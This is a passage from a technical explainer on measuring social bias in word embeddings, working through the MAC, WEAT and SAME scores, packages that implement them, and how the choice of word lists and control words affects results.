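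### The formula in steps

MAC takes a single pool of identity words, T, and several lists of attribute words, A₁ to Aₖ. For religion, the pool includes "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and each religion has its own list of stereotypes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one identity word and one attribute list, and compute the cosine distance from the identity word to each word in the list.
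2. Average these distances.
3. Repeat for every combination of identity word and attribute list.
4. Average all the results from step 3.

As a formula, with S(t, Aⱼ) for the average in step 2:

MAC = (sum of S(t, Aⱼ) over all identity words and all lists) / (number of identity words × number of lists)

Manzini and colleagues treat two word vectors at right angles, which have a cosine distance of 1, as having no association, so they interpret a MAC closer to 1 as less bias.

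Anyone programming MAC from a published formula should check what each divisor represents. Manzini and colleagues use N for both the number of attribute lists and, in the step 2 average, the number of words in a list. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak correct this, but their final formula omits the division by the number of lists, which their description in words includes. Following the formula as written would triple a score based on three lists.

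### An example with published distances

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also print 15 of the 165 distances for religion in the Reddit embedding that Manzini and colleagues studied. Three of them involve the word "muslim":

| Attribute word | List it comes from | Distance from "muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| uneducated | stereotypes of Muslims | 0.52 |
| hairy | stereotypes of Jews | 0.88 |
| conservative | stereotypes of Christians | 0.45 |

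If "muslim" were the only identity word and each list held just one word, MAC would be (0.52 + 0.88 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.617.

The closest of the three words is "conservative", which the researchers chose as a stereotype of Christians. It lowers the score more than "uneducated" does, and the score would be the same if the two words swapped lists. A low MAC therefore doesn't show that the embedding links Muslims with stereotypes of Muslims.

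Some of the other distances are above 1, which means the cosine similarity is negative. "Bible" and "cheap" are at 1.22, and "quran" and "hairy" are at 1.18. These pairs raise the average and can hide close ones. For example, "muslim" and "uneducated" are at 0.52, but averaging that with the 1.18 for "quran" and "hairy" gives 0.85, which on its own looks like a weak association.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say that the division into attribute lists plays no real role in MAC, and that a tester could just as well average over all the attribute words at once. This is exactly true only if the lists have the same length. MAC gives every list equal weight, so a word in a short list counts for more than a word in a long one. The religion lists have four, three and four words, so each word in the three-word Christian list has a weight of 1/9 in an identity word's score, and each word in the other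 two lists has a weight of 1/12. If one list had two words and another had twenty, each word in the short list would count ten times as much.

### Distance or similarity?

The documentation for WEFE, a Python library for measuring bias in word embeddings, mixes up similarity and distance, as Manzini and colleagues' paper does. It describes MAC as an average of cosine similarities, but the results it shows are distances. In its gender example, "daughter" has a value of 0.55 for family words and 0.93 for career words. If these were similarities, "daughter" would be closer to words like "salary" than to words like "marriage". The source code confirms that they are distances. A comment in WEFE's MAC function labels the result a mean cosine similarity, but the function computes it with "distance.cosine".

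The R package sweater is harder to interpret. Chan's manual, *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, describes the final score as a mean cosine distance, with lower values for stronger associations, but describes the individual values behind it as similarities. The help page *Calculation of MAC Effect Size* uses both descriptions for the same result. In Chan's code, the final score is the mean of the stored values, so it is a distance only if those values are distances.

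You can check whether any package returns distances or similarities by entering the same single word as both the identity word and the attribute word. A result of 0 means distances, and 1 means similarities.

Sweater also accepts only one attribute list at a time. To get MAC for three lists, the user must run it three times with the same identity words and average the results. The package's introduction, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *sweater* page, calls MAC the simplest form of bias detection and illustrates it with 76 occupation words and 20 male words. Because the query includes no female words, the result can't show whether the occupations are closer to male words than to female ones.

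In that example, the occupations fill the role of Manzini and colleagues' identity words, and the male words fill the role of their attribute words. Swapping the roles doesn't change the score when each has only one list, because the cosine between two words is the same in either order. With several lists of unequal length, swapping the roles changes the weights and can change the score.

### The Reddit study and its scores

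Manzini and colleagues calculated their scores from word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million Reddit sentences, the same ones they used for their analogies. The sentences come from a larger collection by native and non-native speakers of English, whose compilers worked out where the writers came from using posts in country-specific forums and labels that users chose for themselves. Manzini and colleagues kept only the writers from the United States, because social bias there has been studied extensively. They took the gender words from earlier work on embeddings, and most of the stereotypes for race and religion from social science.

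These are the scores before they altered the embedding to reduce bias. The last column is 1 minus MAC.

| Identity dimension | MAC | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.141 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.108 |

The scores don't rank the three kinds of bias, because each score uses different words. The gender score is by far the lowest, which would suggest the strongest bias if values nearer 1 mean less bias. But it may be low because Reddit users stereotype women and men more, or because the words in the gender lists appear in similar contexts for some other reason, and MAC can't be used to tell which. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also doubt that an average similarity of 0.14 is large enough to count as bias, given that Manzini and colleagues had no neutral words for comparison.

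The Reddit religion score of 0.859 also appears in WEFE's documentation as the result of a religion query on the Google News vectors, with 15 identity words and 11 attribute words. The match is unexplained, and it would be surprising for two embeddings trained on such different text to agree to three decimals by chance. The Reddit figure is worth recomputing from the Reddit vectors before relying on it.

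### MAC as the product of two averages

A short derivation shows how much information MAC discards. Scale every vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two words is their dot product. The distance between an identity word t and an attribute word a is then

1 − t · a

Averaging over the words in list j replaces a with the list's average vector, āⱼ:

S(t, Aⱼ) = 1 − t · āⱼ

Averaging over the lists replaces āⱼ with ā, the average of the list averages. Averaging over the identity words replaces t with their average, t̄. The result is

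MAC = 1 − t̄ · ā

The score therefore depends on only two vectors, one for all the identity words together and one for all the attribute words together. Exchanging the vectors of "church" and "mosque" would give each word the other's associations but leave t̄, and so MAC, unchanged. Exchanging "greedy", from the list of Jewish stereotypes, with "terrorist", from the list of Muslim ones, would also leave MAC unchanged, because both lists have four words.

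WEFE's religion query shows what this means in practice. The next table averages the distances it prints, with five identity words for each religion.

| Identity words | Stereotypes of Jews | Stereotypes of Christians | Stereotypes of Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judaism | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.908 |
| Christianity | 0.868 | 0.814 | 0.839 |
| Islam | 0.893 | 0.858 | 0.803 |

MAC is the average of the nine numbers, 0.859. The words for Islam are closest to the stereotypes of Muslims, and the words for Christianity are closest to the stereotypes of Christians. But the words for Judaism are also closest to the stereotypes of Christians, and of the three sets of words, those for Christianity are closest to the stereotypes of Jews. MAC would still be 0.859 if the nine numbers were rearranged in any order, including one in which no religion matches its own stereotypes.

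### What a bias score should detect

Schröder and colleagues (2021) propose formal tests for bias scores. They define bias as a difference between groups, so an attribute word such as "nurse" is unbiased if its average cosine with the identity words is the same for every group. They then set four requirements, for which they use these names:

- *Magnitude-comparable*: the highest and lowest possible scores don't depend on where the identity words lie in a particular embedding.
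- *Unbiased-trustworthy*: the score takes its "no bias" value if every attribute word is equally close to all groups, and only then.
- *Skew-sensitive*: the score moves away from the "no bias" value whenever the attribute words on average lean towards one group.
- *Stereotype-sensitive*: the score moves away from that value whenever different attribute words lean differently, for example "nurse" towards women and "engineer" towards men.

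A trustworthy score must be sensitive to both skew and stereotype. MAC is sensitive to neither, and it is not trustworthy. In the proof, "she" and "he" point in exactly opposite directions, so a word's distances from the two always add up to 2. If "secretary" is 0.4 from "she", it is 1.6 from "he", and the average is 1, which is supposed to mean no bias.

Real gender words such as "man" and "woman" don't point in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.77 in the Google News vectors. But the problem can occur even when words don't point in opposite directions. The next table uses invented distances, with "she" and "he" as the identity words and "secretary" and "engineer" as the attribute words.

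| Pattern | "secretary" to she / he | "engineer" to she / he | MAC | WEAT effect size | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 | undefined | 0 |
| Opposite leanings | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Both lean female | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.7 | undefined | 0.29 |

MAC is 0.7 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a stereotyped embedding from an even-handed one. It also indicates bias in the first row, where neither word leans. Schröder and colleagues warn that MAC may indicate bias simply because an embedding's vectors are all close together.

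In WEFE's gender example, the family words lean slightly female and the career words lean slightly male. The family words have an average cosine distance of 0.730 from the female words and 0.774 from the male words, while the career words average 0.938 from the female words and 0.925 from the male words. MAC is 0.842, and it would still be 0.842 if the two leanings were reversed.

The 2021 preprint contains an incorrect proof that MAC meets the requirement of comparability. The proof treats a word at right angles to all the identity words as reaching an extreme value, but its cosine distance from each of them is 1, the middle of the scale. In a later version, Schröder and colleagues reverse the result. They rewrite MAC with average vectors, which shows that the range for a single attribute word depends on the length of the identity words' average vector. If two identity words have a cosine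 of 0.77, that length is 0.94, and MAC can run from 0.06 to 1.94. If their cosine is 0, the length is 0.71, and the range is 0.29 to 1.71. The same MAC can therefore be nearer the end of its possible range in one embedding than in another.

### WEAT's effect size fails too

WEAT's difference score for a single word is trustworthy, because it is 0 exactly when the word is equally close to both groups. But it isn't comparable between embeddings, since its largest possible value depends on how far apart the two groups' average vectors are. The effect size is comparable, because it always lies between −2 and 2, but it can miss a bias.

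One reason is that it only measures whether X and Y differ in the way the tester expected. Suppose X contains "secretary" and "engineer", and Y contains "nurse" and "pilot". If "secretary" and "nurse" lean equally towards women, and "engineer" and "pilot" lean equally towards men, all four words lean, but the two groups have the same average, so the effect size is 0. If every word leans by the same amount in the same direction, as in the last row of the table, the formula divides 0 by 0.

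A small gap can also produce a large effect size, because dividing by the standard deviation raises the result when the words within each group have similar scores. If every word in X had a difference score of 0.001 and every word in Y had −0.001, the effect size would be 2, the maximum. Schröder and colleagues found a related problem with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A short list of job titles separated the male and female stereotypes more clearly than a longer list did, but had a lower effect size.

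The 2021 preprint opens its argument with a less convincing example. It reports an effect size of 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist" in BERT. Replacing "bishop" and "sociologist" with the more strongly stereotyped "lawmaker" and "nurse" reduced the effect size to 0.00002. This can't happen if both male jobs have higher difference scores than both female jobs, because the effect size for two such pairs is always at least 1.15. Either the effect size or the description of the words must be wrong, though the general proof doesn't depend on this example.

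### SAME, the proposed replacement

Schröder and colleagues' own score is SAME ("Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings"). For two groups, it divides a word's difference score by the distance between the groups' average vectors. The result is the cosine between the word and the direction from one average to the other, so it lies between −1 and 1. SAME then averages the absolute values over all the attribute words, so that female and male leanings can't cancel out. In the table of invented distances, each leaning word has a difference score of 0.2. If "she" and "he" have a cosine of 0.77, the distance between them is 0.68, and SAME is 0.2 / 0.68 = 0.29.

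SAME gives the same value whether two words lean in opposite directions or the same one, so there are two companion scores. The skew score is the average with the signs left in, which is 0 when the words lean in opposite directions and 0.29 when both lean female. The stereotype score is the standard deviation of the signed values, which is 0.29 in the first case and 0 in the second. The printed formula for the stereotype score divides by the number of words outside the square root, so it doesn't give the standard deviation described in the text, and the score shrinks as the word list gets longer.

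For more than two groups, the tester picks one group as a reference and finds the direction from its average vector to that of each other group. After removing any overlap between these directions, the tester computes the word's cosine with each one and takes the square root of the sum of the squares. The choice of reference group affects the separate cosines but not the total. The later version of the preprint uses this method. The 2021 version adds the absolute cosines instead, so a word with a cosine of 0.7 in each of two directions could score 1.4, above the stated maximum of 1.

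To compare the scores, Schröder and colleagues further trained 330 BERT models on sentences about 258 occupations, setting how often each occupation appeared with a male or a female pronoun. They then checked how well each score recovered the pronoun shares. The average R² was about 0.4 for SAME and for WEAT's difference score, which differ only by a constant factor within one model, and about 0 for MAC. An R² of 0.4 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the results varied widely between models. The experiments covered only two genders and one kind of contextual model, so the evidence for SAME with three or more groups is mathematical.

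### The case for MAC

MAC was the most stable score in one experiment, in which Schröder and colleagues repeatedly scored a random half of the occupations and compared the result with the score for the full list. As a share of each score's range, MAC changed by 0.001 on average, SAME by 0.0016 and WEAT by 0.04. But a score can be stable without measuring the right thing, and an average over every pair of words naturally changes little when half the pairs are missing.

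A better argument for MAC is that it can detect associations shared equally by all groups, which the other scores leave out. In setting their requirements, Schröder and colleagues assume that bias is a difference between groups. Manzini and colleagues instead choose attribute words that shouldn't be associated with any of the identity words. If "greedy" were equally close to the words for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, its difference scores and SAME would be 0, but MAC could still be well below 1. Someone who objects to a link between "terrorist" and any religion would want to know about such a link even if it were equally strong for all of them.

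MAC is also simple to calculate for any number of groups, and it can summarise how close a fixed set of identity words is to a fixed set of stereotypes. Chan advises using it only for comparisons, such as before and after debiasing. Schröder and colleagues see no advantages in MAC and argue against using it at all. Their advice goes too far if the tester wants to measure overall closeness, but a claim about which group an embedding stereotypes needs the average for each pairing of group and attribute list. For three religions and three attribute lists, that means publishing nine numbers alongside the MAC score.

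## Choosing word lists and testing how much they matter

Both measures start from words that a person picked. In an analogy test, these are the given words or the gendered pair, and in MAC they are the identity and attribute lists. An analogy program searches the vocabulary for its answer, but MAC can't detect a stereotype missing from its lists. A tester therefore needs to know how much of a score comes from the embedding and how much from the choice of words.

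### The lists behind the published MAC scores

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print the lists that Manzini and colleagues compiled.

| Identity dimension | Identity words | Attribute words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14, in seven pairs such as "uncle–aunt" | 12 jobs for men ("lawyer", "rancher"), 13 for women ("maid", "librarian") |
| Race | 9 different words, in five sets of three | 6 for white people ("manager", "redneck"), 4 for Asian people ("engineer", "laborer"), 5 for Black people ("musician", "criminal") |
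| Religion | 15, in five sets of three | 4 for Jews ("greedy", "hairy"), 3 for Christians ("conservative", "familial"), 4 for Muslims ("violent", "dirty") |

The gender attributes are all jobs, so the gender score doesn't measure whether the embedding links women with "gentle" or men with "aggressive". The identity words leave out nonbinary people, Hispanic and Native American people, and all but three religions. The words for white people include "America" and "Europe", although many Black and Asian people live in both. Some race words appear in more than one set. "Asian" is in three of the five, so it counts three times if the tester pools the sets without removing duplicates.

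Some of the sources are old. For stereotypes of Jews, Manzini and colleagues cite Alan Dundes's 1971 article on ethnic slurs and a 2000 book by Joel Fetzer on attitudes towards immigration. They give sources for each group but not for each word, so readers can't tell why "hairy" is on the list or whether the stereotype was still common when Reddit users wrote the text. They warn that the lists rest on American data, may not suit other countries and may be subjective.

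It is also unclear exactly which words went into the calculation. The printed stereotypes of Christians are "judgemental", "conservative" and "familial", but one of Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's 15 sample distances is for "critical", which they label as a stereotype of Christians.

The identity words for religion mix people, buildings, books and faiths. In the 15 sample distances, the words for people ("jew", "muslim" and "rabbi") average 0.77, and the words for holy books average 1.11. The comparison is rough because the sample pairs each word with different attributes, but attributes such as "uneducated" and "hairy" describe people, not books. Leaving out the Torah, the Bible and the Quran would probably lower the MAC score, making the embedding look more biased even though it hadn't changed.

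### Where the words come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the lists came from. Some papers took their lists from more than one source.

| Source | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the text under study | 7 | Words with unintended meanings slip in if nobody checks |
| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | The words may be rarer, or mean something else, in the new text |
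| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers trust a well-known list without testing it |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' own stereotypes |
| Dictionaries and lexicons | 3 | A list that works for one kind of text may fail for another |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes become part of the definition |
| Government population data | 2 | Mostly American data, with crude definitions of groups |

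One list for "ugliness" includes "fat", "chubby", "obese" and "wrinkled". If a test with that list finds that a group is close to ugliness, the result may only mean that people write about the group's weight or age. A list of unpleasant words includes "divorce", which is probably near "wife" whatever the writers think of wives.

Lists of names can fail to separate the groups at all. In the collection, the lists of Black and white surnames both include "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno check for this with a coherence score. They find the direction between two lists, rank the whole vocabulary along it, and take the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Career words and family words score 0.93, but these two lists of surnames score 0.05, so a difference score based on the surnames would mean little, whatever its size.

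One study tested how much the choice of list changes a result. It took six lists that earlier papers had used for women and computed each list's cosine similarity with an average vector for unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels. The results varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies, and varied similarly in Google News vectors.

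van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, reproduced the study and printed all six lists in full. The lists have between 8 and 23 words each. Two include "witch", which is not a neutral word for a woman. Another consists of 20 jobs and roles, such as "nanny", "nurse" and "socialite", and has no words that mean "woman". Some of the variation therefore comes from comparing lists that don't measure the same thing. But all six came from published papers, and a tester who reused a list because it was labelled "female" could have picked any of them.

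Van der Togt and colleagues wrote all the code themselves because the original was not public. Most results held, including the variation between the lists for women. One result held in Wikipedia text, where a single direction captured less of the difference between two paired lists when the lists were similar in meaning, but in the book reviews this trend was almost absent or slightly reversed. The team released its code as a toolkit that can run these checks on any list and embedding.

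### Ambiguous words, capitals and plurals

"Black" and "white" are the obvious identity words for two racial groups, but they are also colours and surnames, and a static embedding gives each word one vector for all its uses. If "black" mostly describes clothes and cars in the text, its vector will probably be further from "criminal" than a vector for the racial sense alone would be, making MAC higher. "Caucasian" avoids the colour sense but is rarer and more formal. "African" also appears in news about the continent. A quick way to check which sense dominates is to look at a word's nearest neighbours. If the words nearest to "black" are "blue" and "grey", the vector mostly represents a colour.

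Capital letters and plurals matter too, because many embeddings store "professor", "Professor" and "professors" as three separate words. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this affects difference scores in the Google News vectors. Using 320 occupations and ten gendered pairs, such as "she–he" and "mary–john", they checked whether each occupation still leaned toward the same gender after a change that shouldn't matter. The next table gives their agreement scores (kappa), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last three rows use the 230 occupations for which the embedding has every form.

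| What changes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The gendered pair, among the ten pairs | 0.45 |
| Capital letters in the pair, such as "She–He" for "she–he" | 0.42 |
| The occupation becomes plural | 0.46 |
| The occupation gets a capital first letter | 0.58 |
| The occupation is all in capitals | 0.29 |

When bias is measured with the word pair "she–he", "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female. Agreement between "gal–guy" and "Gal–Guy" was only 0.03, possibly because "Guy" is also a man's name.

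Some of these reversals are trivial. A word whose score moves from 0.01 to −0.01 is close to neutral both times. However, changing the pair moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation in 69% of cases, and only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs.

The choice of pair can also determine whether a test finds a known stereotype. Zhang and colleagues took traits from a 1974 psychological inventory, which lists "assertive" as desirable in men and "compassionate" as desirable in women. They compared each trait's gender leaning in the embedding with its classification in the inventory. Agreement was 0.45 with "mother–father", 0.35 with "she–he" and 0.07 with "woman–man". Someone who used only "woman–man" would conclude that the embedding barely contained the stereotype. Analogies have this problem too, because each one depends on a single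 pair. This is in addition to the problem Zhang and colleagues see in the "homemaker" answer, which they attribute to word similarity.

### One pair or many

An average over many pairs is steadier than a score from one pair. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on two Reddit forums and on Wikipedia articles, 32 times for each combination of text and method. They scored words with 23 gendered pairs and used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire's questions measure the same thing, to measure how well the pairs agree. Alpha was mostly above 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable agreement.

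This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but alpha increases with the number of items. If n pairs have equally variable scores and an average correlation of r with each other, then

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.72, so individual pairs can agree poorly with each other even when their average is fairly reliable. This is a reason to use many pairs and to distrust any result based on a single pair.

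The same check works for attribute words. The eight words for mathematics agreed well in vectors trained on r/AskScience, but in vectors trained on r/AskHistorians their agreement was low and varied with the training method and scoring rule. A word list therefore needs to be checked again for each new text.

Du and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring a word against a pair: the difference score, a dot product that doesn't scale the word's own vector to length 1, and a count of how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean each way. Across words, the three sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so they would rank words in a similar order. They agreed much less on which gendered pairs gave a particular word its highest scores. Changing the scoring rule and the list together would make it hard to tell which had changed the result.

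### Rare words

Vectors for rare words depend more on the random numbers that training starts from than vectors for common words do. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, Du and colleagues found poor agreement between training runs for 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words and 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Because these shares are so small, this matters mainly for a short list of unusual words. Singular pairs such as "boy–girl" were also steadier than plural ones such as "boys–girls".

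Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, describe a frequency problem that retraining doesn't solve. They treat a word as unbiased if the text links it equally to two identity words, which makes its dot products with them equal. But the cosine divides each dot product by the vectors' lengths, which depend partly on word frequency. Suppose a word's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 1.2 with both identity words, whose vectors have lengths 3 and 2. The cosines are 1.2 / (2 × 3) = 0.2 and 1.2 / (2 × 2) = 0.3, so the word appears to lean towards the second identity word only because that word's vector is shorter.

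The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's statistics exactly, which real vectors don't. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed with pairs such as "man" and "woman", which occur about equally often. It could be more serious for "church" and "synagogue", because English text probably mentions churches far more often than synagogues.

### Missing words

Researchers usually leave out words that the embedding doesn't contain, because a program can't score them. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) ran the same gender tests on the Google News vectors and on a small embedding with 7,400 words. The small one came from GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The table gives WEAT effect sizes, with p-values in brackets.

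| Test | Words missing from GAP | Google News | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1 of 8 and 1 of 8 | 1.37 (0.001) | 1.44 (0.002) |
| Mathematics and arts | 6 of 8 and 1 of 8 | 1.02 (0.017) | 1.04 (0.096) |
| Strength and weakness | 7 of 15 and 9 of 15 | 0.89 (0.006) | 0.77 (0.002) |
| Intelligence and appearance | 21 of 25 and 18 of 25 | 0.98 (0.0001) | −0.64 (0.999) |

For mathematics and arts, the effect sizes are almost the same, but the GAP result is not statistically significant, probably because only two mathematics words were left. For intelligence and appearance, the direction of the effect reverses. This could mean that the balanced text really is different, or that the four remaining intelligence words are unusual. Rerunning the Google News test with only the words that GAP contains would help separate the two explanations. Anyone comparing embeddings should use only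 words that all of them contain.

### Choosing words to get a result

Short lists make it easy to get the result one wants. Ethayarajh and colleagues used WEAT to test whether "door" or "curtain" is the more male word, with a single word for each gender. "Door" was more male when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both tests gave the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

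The effect size and p-value are meaningless here because each side has only one word. The standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. There are only two ways to split two words into two groups, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5.

A third pair, "girlish" and "boyish", gave an effect size of −2 and a p-value of 0.5 for "door" and "curtain". Ethayarajh and colleagues call this inconclusive, but the negative effect size just means that "door" was closer to "boyish", as it was to "masculine". If they had entered "boyish" first, the effect size would have been 2 and the p-value 0. Two of the three pairs therefore show "door" as more male, so the results are more consistent than they look. A tester who tried several pairs and published only one could still have reported either answer. Such selective reporting is harder with long lists,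 and harder still if the tester has to name the words in advance.

### How long a list should be

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak think the usual lists of 5 to 50 words are often too short, because they leave wide margins of uncertainty in the results. In *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021) propose a way to test particular lists. They apply a bias measure to many subsets of the lists, on one embedding they know to be biased and another that serves as an unbiased reference. If the scores vary little and settle quickly, the lists are robust. The difference between the two embeddings' scores indicates whether the measure can detect bias with those lists.

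Spliethöver and Wachsmuth demonstrate the method on WEAT and two other measures, but a tester could also apply it to MAC. The method requires an embedding that everyone accepts as unbiased, which is hard to find. Even without one, it is worth scoring random halves of a list separately. If the two scores differ substantially, the list is too short or mixes different concepts.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

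Large lexicons reduce the influence of any one word, but checking them for ambiguous words takes a lot of work. The longest list in Antoniak and Mimno's collection has 1,460 words. A lexicon of positive and negative words that suits product reviews also may not suit court records.

Another option is to take the attribute words from the embedding itself. Chaloner and Maldonado grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar words and took the most male and most female words from each, as measured against 11 male and 11 female identity words. In a Google News cluster about food, the male words included "knockwurst" and the female words included "bake_brownies". They then tested the clusters with WEAT, and many had effect sizes of 1.97. This test is circular because they had chosen the words for their extreme difference scores and then tested those same scores. The clusters are useful for finding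 stereotypes to test on other text, but the effect sizes are not evidence for those stereotypes.

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, scored the 100,000 most frequent words (after some filtering) in five text-embedding models. For each word, they divided its difference score for two groups by the standard deviation of its cosines with both lists. The table shows how many words leaned toward each group.

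| Model | Closer to female than male words | Closer to White than Black words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 81% |
| BGE-M3 | 46% or 54% | 96% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33% | 85% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 82% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14% | 91% |

For BGE-M3, the paper gives 54% as the male share in one place and the female share in another.

This approach can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. The words closest to the female list formed clusters about fashion, beauty and health care in several models, and those closest to the male list formed clusters about sport, technology and business. But many clusters just grouped first names or words with the same part of speech, and GPT-3.5 labelled the clusters, so the last step still involved some judgement about what counts as a theme.

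For the gender identity words, Chuthamsatid and colleagues reused eight words per group from the original WEAT study. For race, ChatGPT-3.5 generated the lists. The White list includes "American", "British", "Canadian" and "German", and the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian", "Jamaican" and "Kenyan". Most ordinary English words probably appear more often near "American" than near "Congolese", so they would be closer to the White list even if the text contained no racial stereotypes. The shares of 81% to 96% may therefore have more to do with nationality and word frequency than with race. Scoring the vocabulary again with the nationalities removed from both lists would show how much they affect these shares.

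The gender lists are better matched, but the shares are still hard to interpret. If a model's vectors for male words are closer to the centre of the vocabulary, almost every word will lean male, even words unrelated to gender. Ranking the words by difference score largely avoids this problem, because a shift that affects every word about equally barely changes their order.

### A routine for testing the lists

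No list is free of these problems, but a tester can find out how much they affect a result:

1. Write down the lists, with a source for each word, before computing any scores. Decide in advance how to treat capitals, plurals and missing words.
2. Check each word's frequency and nearest neighbours in the embedding, and replace ambiguous words before looking at any scores.
3. Compute the score with the full lists, and with any control lists of neutral words.
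4. Drop one word at a time, from the identity lists as well as the attribute lists, and recompute the score.
5. Swap in a second list for the same group from a different source, such as names in place of group labels.
6. Publish the lists exactly as the program used them, including repeated words, and report the lowest and highest scores beside the main one.

For MAC, dropping an identity word doesn't require a new run. If there are n identity words and the dropped word has an average distance of m, the new score is

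(n × MAC − m) / (n − 1)

With 15 identity words, dropping one whose average is 0.1 below the MAC score raises the score by only 0.1 / 14, or about 0.007, so MAC will nearly always pass this test. Even removing all five words for one religion hardly changes the score in WEFE's religion query. The score is 0.859 with all 15 identity words, and it would be 0.846 without the words for Judaism, 0.868 without those for Christianity, and 0.863 without those for Islam.

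The tester should therefore repeat steps 4 and 5 for each pairing of a group with an attribute list. In the same query, the average distance from the stereotypes of Muslims is 0.803 to the words for Islam and 0.839 to those for Christianity, a gap of 0.036. If that gap disappears when the tester drops "terrorist", the claim that the embedding stereotypes Muslims depends on that one word.

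## Deciding whether a score is evidence of bias

A MAC score means little without the score that harmless words would get for comparison. Manzini and colleagues compared their scores with 1, but they did not check whether ordinary words in the Reddit embedding actually score 1 against words like "mosque" or "daughter". If words like "hamburger" and "clock" also scored 0.86 against the religion words, a score of 0.86 for a list of stereotypes would not be evidence of bias.

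### Control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added two control lists. The neutral list has more than 200 words, such as "hamburger", "velociraptor" and "clock". The human list has about 85 words from everyday life, such as "breakfast", "walk" and "visitor", because words about human activities may be closer to identity words than other words are, even without any stereotype. The researchers then sorted every pair of an identity word and another word into four types:

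- *associated*: the other word is a stereotype of the same group, as with "muslim" and "terrorist"
- *different*: it is a stereotype of another group, as with "muslim" and "greedy"
- *human*: it comes from the human list
- *neutral*: it comes from the neutral list

If an embedding contains the stereotypes, the associated pairs should have the shortest distances.

A first check turns each Reddit MAC score into a band around a cosine similarity of 0. For religion, 1 minus the MAC score is 0.14, so the band runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The table gives the share of pairs outside the band.

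| Identity dimension | Band | Associated | Different | Human | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | ±0.14 | 64% | 57% | 45% | 44% |
| Race | ±0.11 | 67% | 61% | 33% | 54% |
| Gender | ±0.38 | 53% | 47% | 13% | 4% |

Almost half of the harmless pairs for religion are outside the band, but this doesn't show that the MAC score is worthless. The check compares single pairs with an average, and it counts pairs that are unusually far apart as well as pairs that are unusually close. If the neutral cosines averaged exactly 0 with a standard deviation of 0.18, about 44% of them would be outside ±0.14, and the MAC score for the neutral words would still be 1.

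The average distances for each type are more informative. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak estimated them for three embeddings.

| Word lists | Embedding | Stereotypes compared with control words | Own group's stereotypes compared with other groups' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | no clear gap | no closer |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | no clear gap | no closer |
| Race | Reddit | closer than both control lists | no clear difference |
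| Gender | Google News | closer than both control lists | about the same |
| Gender | GloVe | closer than neutral words, but not human words | about the same |
| Gender | Reddit | much closer, about 0.6 against 0.9 | about the same |

The Reddit gender score of 0.623 is therefore low even for its own embedding. But each gender's words are about as close to the other gender's jobs as to its own, so the low score isn't evidence that the embedding links women to women's jobs. It may be low because job titles and gender words both refer to people, which few words on the human list do. A better control would be a list of job titles without a strong gender stereotype. If those also averaged about 0.6, the Reddit score wouldn't be evidence of stereotypes.

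These averages also hide large differences between identity words. In one plot, the words closest to "muslim" were mostly stereotypes of Muslims, followed by stereotypes of other religions and then the control words. For "priest", the closest words came from the human list. Both are identity words for religion, and MAC averages them together.

Control lists also need checking. The neutral list includes "eid", "parable" and "epistles", which are not neutral in a test about religion. A few such words hardly change the average for a list this long, but they could matter in a control list of ten words.

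### Averages and false confidence

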